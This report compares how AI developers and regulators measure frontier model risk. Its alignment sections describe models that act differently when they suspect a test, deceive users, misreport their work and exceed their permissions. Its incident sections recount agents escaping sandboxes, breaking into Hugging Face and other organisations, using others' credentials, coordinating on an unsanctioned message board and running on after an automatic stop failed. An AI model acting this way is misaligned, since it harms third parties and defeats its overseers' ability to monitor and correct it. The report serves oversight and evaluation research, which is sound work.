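| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
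| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
| Cyberattack | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | No formal threshold, but a commitment to keep assessing the risk |
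| Automated AI research | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months; or the model is a superhuman researcher | One year brings as much progress as two years did on average between 2018 and 2024 |

The weapons thresholds look alike, but neither includes a number, so one tester might take "meaningful" help to mean doubling a novice's chance of success, while another might require a tenfold increase. Only one of the companies had a threshold for cyberattacks.

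The thresholds for AI research do contain numbers, but they measure different things. OpenAI measures the calendar time between generations of models and looks for a fivefold acceleration over 2024. Anthropic measured growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, and looked for a doubling of the average rate over six earlier years. The two measures cannot be converted into each other. Neither threshold includes a time horizon, so even a perfectly robust result from METR would not have settled whether a model had crossed either one. The NRC, by contrast, states its threshold for scrams in the same units as the indicator, so anyone can check whether a plant is above 3.0.

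Two critiques published in the summer of 2026 describe the same gap from the point of view of regulation. In the first, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law clause by clause. Khan (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods nobody has developed. She writes that developers and governments have no agreed method for testing cyber or biological-weapons capability, and that they are even further from agreeing on one for loss of control over a model or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

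The blueprint would have a federal centre work out the methods later, together with the companies it measures. The blueprint treats existing state laws, European rules and voluntary commitments as a foundation. Khan replies that these do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so aligning them would be a large project in itself. She also points out that OpenAI does not define "severe risk", although several of the blueprint's obligations depend on that phrase.

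In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen was previously chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They object that tests become less useful over time, that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that later changes, and that testers often do not report how uncertain their results are. METR's intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much uncertainty a single published figure can leave out.

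Under one proposal, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, but only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would guard against companies choosing measures that make them look good. But developers might be slower to accept definitions written by outsiders rather than peers. INPO's performance objectives had authority with nuclear plants partly because the plants had helped to write them.

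### One test for several companies' models

The strongest evidence that common measurement is possible comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In the research that varied token budgets, the institute tested models from different companies on the same simulated attack on a corporate network and counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

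This test used the same task, budget and scoring rule for each company. Khan is right that the industry has no agreed method for measuring cyber capability, but the test shows that the obstacle is not purely technical. An outside body can build a test, get access to competing models and publish comparable results.

The institute chose the definition and the counting rules itself, but that did not lead developers to accept a threshold. Nobody has established whether completing 10 steps, or 20, should trigger stronger safeguards. The test's validity is also debatable, because real networks have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. Like any other test, it can also become too easy, because it cannot measure further improvement once a model completes all 32 steps.

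Developers could still adopt such a test even if they didn't design it. They would have to agree to submit every model before release, use the same version of the test and the same budget, and accept the same consequences for the same score. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body would include thresholds of this kind. Even with a shared test for cyberattack capability, developers would still lack one for weapons and loss of control.

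### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers avoid the problem of choosing tests by comparing models on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki argued that the many techniques used to build modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of data. A single number that tracks pretraining would therefore track the source of all the particular capabilities.

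To calculate perplexity, one gives the model a passage that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. In general, for *N* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>:

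log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

In the example, the log-perplexity is ln 4, or 1.39. OpenAI reports this measure, and lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on code that OpenAI had written for its own use and kept out of training. In natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to choosing among about 2.5.

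Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects AI to speed up pretraining research, possibly as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring will keep pace. He did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

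A limit on perplexity would be easier to anticipate than a limit on test scores. Developers can often forecast a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could tell that a model was likely to reach the limit before they built it. They also wouldn't run out of material to measure perplexity on, because fresh text is always available.

### Does perplexity measure danger?

The score does not show which dangers a model poses. OpenAI saw striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once its models scored below 0.8. After it moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get answers to mathematical problems that had been open for years. But Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing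 for them.

That uncertainty is part of his case for the measure. A fall in perplexity may be a sign that a model will soon gain an ability nobody has tested for, whereas a test of hacking can detect only hacking. But such a sign gives a developer no basis for setting the limit at 0.70 rather than 0.72 or 0.65. The NRC's risk models linked a higher scram rate to an estimated frequency of core damage. For perplexity, the only comparable evidence is OpenAI's own list of what it noticed at each level.

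The more serious difficulty is that perplexity measures only pretraining, while developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, especially training it to reason at length before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. By his reading, apart from one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is presumably why he also wants limits based on other measurements. Those would bring back the disagreements described above.

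The score also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose a model's score improves from 0.76 to 0.70. That removes 13 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but 38 percent if it is 0.60. As models approach the floor, a small change in the score could accompany a large change in ability, so a limit that looked cautious might take effect too late.

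### Do the scores compare across companies?

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the result. Suppose a second developer's system splits the passage in the earlier example into six tokens instead of three, and its model gives the whole passage the same probability, 1/64. The sixth root of 1/64 is 1/2, so the model's perplexity is 2 and its log-perplexity is 0.69, both half the first model's, even though the two models predicted the passage equally well. Developers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, if they agree to do so. The problem may affect even OpenAI's own series, since OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not adjust for the change.

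The choice of text matters more, because a model trained heavily on code may score better on code than an equally capable model trained on conversation. OpenAI's test data resembles what its own engineers write, which could favour its own models. Sharing one dataset would help, but a developer that holds the text can train on it, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score meaningless. A neutral body could instead keep the data secret and run every model on it.

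Microsoft has tried something close to a common test. The day after the proposal, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said he fully supported OpenAI's move towards transparency. According to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology site, Microsoft used OpenAI's evaluation data with permission and published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That is close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft is a longstanding partner and investor in OpenAI, so the exchange is weaker evidence of what competitors such as Google and Anthropic would accept. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Suleyman's view that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

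### How others replied

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed common limits and called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Several people outside OpenAI welcomed the disclosure more than the proposed measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric on which to base limits and hoped other companies would follow. A colleague, speaking personally, was unsure whether perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than computing power, which does not reflect improvements in efficiency. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

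Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but he complains that it has not named a specific metric. The preference is defensible, since a test of hacking is more closely related to danger than a test of predicting code. Developers would still have to choose the tasks, tools, effort, scoring and threshold.

Suleyman promised to share results on data that both companies keep out of training, but he did not promise to stop at any particular score. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that cannot be compared across companies, because he thinks the most urgent thing to know is how each company's models change from one to the next. Publishing such figures would show outsiders when a developer's progress was speeding up. Peers would still need a common dataset to rank developers or hold them all to one limit, and for a limit they would also need a reason to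 think that it marked a real increase in danger.

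## Why measures of alignment are contested

Alignment suits peer rating better than dangerous capability does, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions has a fault for its developer to correct. But developers measure this behavior mostly in situations they have invented, and they disagree about how much the results show about how models behave elsewhere.

### What developers report

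The most common measure of alignment is the rate of unwanted behaviour in staged scenarios, in which a tester gives the model a task and adds an obstacle or a temptation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists five kinds of failure that the company tested for in GPT-6.2: getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking improper actions such as exposing sensitive data, carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents, and violating the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave.

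Small changes to a test scenario can greatly change the measured rate of misbehavior. Anthropic's Siren test gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried or managed to access something there, 21 to 32 percent of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate dropped to about 2 percent or less. Both versions are realistic, since some customers write careful instructions and others don't. The rate also depends on whether testers count only misuse or any attempt to look outside the sandbox.

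These tests produce more transcripts than people can read, so developers use other AI models to grade them. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also pass an answer that contains harmful details because the answer includes a warning. When Anthropic tested a model on a related task, assessing proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60 percent of cases. Spotting a lie in a transcript is probably easier than assessing a proposal, but a company would have to show that it is.

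Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers also assess how much a reader can learn from it. Suppose testers know that a model misbehaved in 100 runs. If a monitor catches 60 from the model's actions alone and 90 when it can also read the reasoning, the reasoning is informative. The test covers only misbehaviour that the testers already know about, and the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the model's choice. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, recommended investigating "obfuscated misaligned reasoning", or bad reasoning that the written text does not plainly show, more deeply.

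Finally, a developer weighs all this evidence and states an overall judgement, for example that the risk from a model is "low".

### From scores to a verdict

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an unusually direct measure of whether the model treated Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. cheema (2026) discusses this measure in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator used interpretability tools, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, to examine each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts,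 compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

Readers cannot draw a conclusion about safety from the 43 percent without knowing what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 1 percent of all transcripts, spread evenly. If suspicion had no effect, the rate without it would also be 1 percent. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved in 10 percent of the transcripts where it suspected a test, the rate would be 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 10, or about 4.9 percent. If suspicion made the model behave worse, the rate would be below 1 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem affects its confidence in the model's safety, but readers cannot work out by how much.

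The verdict on risk does not depend on these scores alone. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR had noticed some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected that there was more. A reviewer can doubt the alignment test and still accept that the risk is low if other evidence supports that conclusion, such as evidence that the model lacks the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR apparently did the same in October 2026, when it questioned the method of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic spent 30 pages of an earlier system card on alignment while saying that its case for safety did not rest on those tests.

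### No record of which models are aligned

When the NRC chose its reactor indicators, it tried them on 17 plants that its managers had already classed as good or bad. Nobody has a comparable list of aligned and misaligned models to try an alignment test on. If every model scores well on a test, the test might be insensitive, or the models might all be aligned. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature".

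Running more tests helps only up to a point. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent scenarios, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 1,700 scenarios, that upper limit is 0.18 percent. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 1,800 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real tasks, which is in doubt.

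The closest thing to a ground truth for alignment tests is how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that models with better scores on one of its tests also tended to behave better in production. This is stronger evidence of validity than most alignment tests have, but it applies only to faults common enough to show up in everyday work. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures can take a long time to appear, and that a safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the company from learning what the model would have done next.

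OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to find rarer faults. They alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adjust their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. But as with capability tests, the number of faults found depends on how hard a company searches, so comparing companies by that number could rank the most diligent one last.

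Even an accurate failure rate would not measure how severe the failures are. In *Claude Mythos*, which discusses an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the most aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. He also warned that a model can look highly aligned without being so.

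### Tests that models recognise

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI tracked how often a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. The share rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. They also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, which suggests that tests make models look better behaved than they are. The 20.6 percent includes only what the model wrote down. Anthropic's 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 is based on the model's internal activity and counts only cases where awareness of being tested affected a choice, so the two figures do not form a trend.

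Later work has made the direction of the error less certain. OpenAI studied models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how they are being assessed. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test had made them look worse. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because a model's behavior depends on what it thinks is being tested. For example, a model that thinks it is being scored on persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in production. A peer body therefore could not correct the scores by marking every company down by a fixed amount.

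Developers do not know how often models recognise tests either. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models do so more consistently than researchers believe. The company calls its methods for measuring this imperfect.

The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from transcripts of real internal work. OpenAI takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, a second AI model simulates the tools' responses, and the model being tested can infer from an inconsistency in them that the setting is artificial. OpenAI expects that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may be obviously fake to the next. If a developer updates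 the environment to keep up, it can no longer compare the results with those of its earlier models, as happens with capability tests.

Another approach is to aim for models that behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for this in the constitution it wrote for Claude. If a developer could show that a model had this property, it would no longer matter whether the model recognised tests. But the developer would first have to estimate how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, and cheema found that this estimate was missing for Mythos 5.2.

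### Training on the measure

If a school drills its pupils on last year's exam paper, their marks on that paper will rise but will no longer show how much of the subject they know, even though nobody cheated. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The problem is especially acute for AI models, because training adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure.

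Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in an alignment test, and its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell. Misalignment did not fall on separate audit measures that they had kept out of training, so they would have concluded that the training worked only if they had relied on the original test alone. They called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

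Other training did carry over: documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs improved alignment on tests that looked nothing like the training material. So a better score after training can reflect a real improvement, and developers can tell by keeping some tests out of training. Siren shows why outsiders would want to know which tests those are. Using a different count from the one above, ETV Bharat reports that Mythos 5 gave in to the temptation 25.8 percent of the time and the newest models 1.6 percent or less. One of Siren's authors said that extra training against breaking rules could be a main reason. The drop may be exactly the improvement Anthropic wanted, but finding out how far it extends beyond situations like Siren's would take a test that the training did not resemble.

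The same problem arises when developers monitor models' reasoning. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, training may remove the mention but leave the shortcut. The monitor then reports fewer problems because it misses more of them. Anthropic added automated monitoring to some of its higher-risk training in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

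If a peer body published its alignment test, members could check that the test was fair, but they could also train their models on it. If it kept the test secret, members would have to accept a bad grade without seeing the questions. By contrast, INPO's reviewers can give every plant their performance objectives in advance, because a plant that prepares by meeting them becomes better run.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

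*Building strong safety evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations based on the company's own experience of these difficulties. It covers more than alignment. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including harm that a user requests and harm that nobody intends, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose. Anthropic says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

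The paper's main example of poor validity is the refusal rate, the share of sensitive requests that a model declines. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) explains that a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, similarly recommends asking, for every AI safety evaluation, what the testers actually measured and then which claims that supports.

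Anthropic also objects to tests that consist of a single question, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Kumari describes Anthropic's alternative, in which one AI model plays the user, responds to the tested model's answers and develops the conversation differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is closer to real use, but it makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. If each reply independently has a 2 percent chance of being inappropriate, the model fails about 10 percent of five-reply conversations and 18 percent of ten-reply ones. Companies would have to agree on the length before they could compare results.

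Even the format of a question, such as whether it is multiple-choice or the order of its options, can change a result. Anthropic recommends that developers unsure where to begin prioritize defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. This is sound advice for any one company, but two companies could follow it and still produce scores that nobody can compare, because each would have defined its own question and hired its own experts.

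### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can act on measures of alignment even when those measures are contested. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in the company's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

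Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better in other ways, completing complex tasks more reliably and being less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Jain described a trade-off between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stops to ask permission. A single score for usefulness would have favoured release, so OpenAI's decision to pause depended on the alignment tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model was behind a separate incident that month, in which an agent in training got past its network restrictions.

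OpenAI shelved a product launch because of these results, which is good evidence that it takes them seriously but weaker evidence that the tests are valid. The company was under scrutiny that summer over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, so caution also helped its public image. Some models behave worse in tests than in production, so OpenAI may have held back a model that would have been acceptable. Delaying a launch unnecessarily is a tolerable error. Passing a misaligned model could be much worse, and OpenAI's decision does not show how often the tests do that.

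### Would a rival accept the result?

OpenAI could use an imperfect test to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, as long as the test missed a similar share of both models' misbehaviour. Suppose a test catches half of each model's misbehaviour. If the measured rate is 2 percent for the old model and 4 percent for the new one, the true rates are 4 and 8 percent, and the new model still misbehaves twice as often. But if the 2 percent were for a rival's model that recognises the test more often, the test might catch only a quarter of its misbehaviour. Its true rate would then be 8 percent, the same as the new model's. Comparisons within one company are safer because its models have more in common, although Anthropic's own figures for test recognition ranged from 32 to 43 percent across four of its models.

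A rival given a bad grade could also complain on other grounds. OpenAI often builds a test after it finds a fault in one of its models, so its tests concentrate on faults it may have trained against. An AI grader may favour its developer's models. The companies also define good behaviour differently. OpenAI tests whether a model follows the Model Spec, while Anthropic trains Claude on its own constitution. Where the two documents differ, a Claude model could lose marks on OpenAI's tests for doing what Anthropic intended. An AI developer could therefore dispute a test's objective, whereas managers at Peach Bottom who disputed INPO's findings argued about particular observations, under objectives the industry had helped to write.

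In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety and alignment evaluations on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. It shows that competitors will submit to each other's tests when the stakes are low. By the time the results came out that August, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and could point to substantial improvements in it. A peer body that wanted its grades to affect a release would have to test models before release, when developers are most reluctant to let a competitor see them.

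In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, partly because Anthropic cannot publish commercially sensitive evidence (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations the institute built of how models used inside AI companies behave when they help with safety research. If the institute ran these simulations on every developer's models, no developer would have to accept a grade from a competitor's test. The developers would still need a common threshold, as they would for the institute's cyberattack test.

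## Counting AI incidents as a shared safety indicator

AI developers could count events in operation, as nuclear operators count scrams, instead of relying on staged tests. The obvious candidates are cases where an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, acts outside its authorised scope or escapes its test environment. These events are outcomes, even though many occur during testing, and enough happened in 2026 to show what counting them would involve.

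### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet from their sandbox on 8 July, looked for material that would help them pass the test, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), conducted with two METR researchers, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board that week.

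Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the breach the next day and went public on 21 July. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Agents in training had reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

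Outsiders were also the first to report other cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it had not been a security incident.

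Australia's prime minister announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that, in a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gone from misconfigured tests into real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April.

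| Event | When it happened | Who first made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September 2026 | 11 months |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | Three months or more for the oldest |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers, 4 September | Months |
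| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 2026 | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | About three months |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | Three days |
| Automatic stop fails during OpenAI training | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Under a week |

Less is public about Google and Meta. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate, lists both among the companies that confirmed containment failures, but gives no dates. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta among the companies that reported incidents months late. A developer can also report an incident involving a competitor's model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said in October that a model from Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

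OpenAI has the most entries in the table, but that does not show it has the worst safety record. It drew more scrutiny than its rivals after July and began publishing reports on smaller cases. A company with no entries may have contained its agents well, or it may not have looked for incidents.

### Tens of thousands, 80 or six

The largest count comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 26 September. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The total includes both failed and successful attempts, and some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

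A number this size is not surprising, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that in one experiment, where escaping the sandbox was the only way to solve the task, Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

The figure of 80 comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told the attorney general's staff that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The attorney general's announcement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions differ, because an agent can escape supervision without attacking anyone. The state says OpenAI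 has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its first batch of reports, which contained six cases. It warned that the cases did not indicate how often its models misbehave.

Anyone comparing OpenAI with a rival could therefore start from six cases, 80, or an unknown share of tens of thousands. These counts are compatible because they cover different companies, settings and degrees of severity, but there is no rule for which of them OpenAI and a rival should report. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment, and it plans to work on one with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

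### What would count as one event

Scrams are easy to count because each one happens to one reactor at one moment, but an AI incident can be counted in several ways. The Hugging Face breach could count as one event because one test led to it, or as at least three because agents also got into an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Counting by agent would give hundreds. The same problem arises in small cases. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that inserted unauthorised instructions into the summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and published them as one case.

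An industry body could settle this by counting each affected organisation once per cause. It would also need a rule for incidents caused by contractors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an earlier ITPro report that misconfigurations from Irregular, an outside testing firm, were behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each developer attributed such incidents to Irregular, no developer's count would include them.

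It is usually easy to establish whether an agent left its test environment, because its traffic either reached an outside address or did not. It is harder to establish whether an agent stayed within its authorised scope. In May OpenAI's agents left each other messages on an internal service, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. Nobody had intended the service for that purpose, though the agents did not break in. Another agent had permission to use the internet, and used it to find and try someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential. A count of escapes alone would have missed both incidents.

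Mechanically, the closest counterpart to a scram may be an automatic stop, when a monitor halts an agent that appears to be misbehaving. Developers could log these stops as reliably as plants log scrams. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, cautions that a flag does not establish that an agent disobeyed and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A company could also lower its count by making its monitor less sensitive. The event of 20 September, among the more worrying of the year, would not have counted because the automatic stop failed. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

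### Legal definitions and deadlines

Legislators have begun to define reportable AI incidents, mostly with far more serious events in mind.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
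| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 | "Incidents", not yet defined | "Rapidly", not yet defined |
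| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misalignment that its staff choose to disclose | Targets of 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. It could qualify only under the provision on deception, which excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion. Most of the other events in 2026 would clearly fall below the law's threshold.

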